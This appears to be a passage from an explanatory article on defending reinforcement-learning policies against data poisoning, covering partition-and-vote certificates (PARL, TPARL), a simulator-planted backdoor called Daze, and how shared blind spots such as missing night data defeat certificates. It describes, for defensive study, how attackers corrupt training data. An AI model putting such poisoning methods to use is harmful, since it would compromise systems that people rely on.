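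The groups in Fang and colleagues' work avoid this problem because each group collects new trajectories with its own policy. A malicious agent can corrupt its own group for as long as training continues, but not the others. A company with a fleet of robots could do the same by giving each subpolicy its own robots and adding what they record only to that subpolicy's partition. But during data collection, each robot would then follow a single subpolicy, which might be poisoned, without the protection of the vote.

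The source of the training data can also be malicious from the start. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes Daze, a backdoor that an attacker plants through the simulator in which a policy trains, without changing any rewards. In environments with discrete actions, the agent generally spent fewer time steps in the attack's "dazed" state than the trigger occupied. If a log comes from such a simulator, every trajectory in it is suspect, and hashing would spread those trajectories across all the partitions. Using several independent simulators and assigning each to its own group of partitions would limit how many votes any one simulator can affect.

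### Stable but wrong actions

Per-state certificates compare the poisoned policy with the clean policy, which may itself perform badly. In Highway with 50 DQN subpolicies, for example, TPARL earned less than half of PARL's return, but its average threshold was almost as high.

A wrong action can get the highest threshold when every subpolicy makes the same mistake. If a company recorded its whole log in daylight, none of its 50 subpolicies has learned to recognise a car at night. They may all vote to go when a car approaches in the dark, which gives the wrong action a threshold of about 25. Adding partitions would not help, because none of them would contain night data.

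Fang and colleagues note that their theorem also covers honest agents who happen to behave like malicious ones, as long as their combined number stays within the limit. A trainer can therefore count a few careless demonstrators as attackers, but this does not help when most demonstrators make the same mistake.

Researchers avoid part of this problem with image classifiers by counting only the images that are both certified and correctly classified. Trainers could do the same for policies at moments where the right action is known. For example, they might collect 200 street scenes in which the car must brake, and count those in which it brakes with a PARL threshold of at least 10. If there are 180, no attack of size 10 can make the car brake in fewer than 180 of these scenes. Where several actions are acceptable, trainers can check that no dangerous action is in the possible action set. Someone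 still has to choose and label the scenes, and the result applies only to those scenes.
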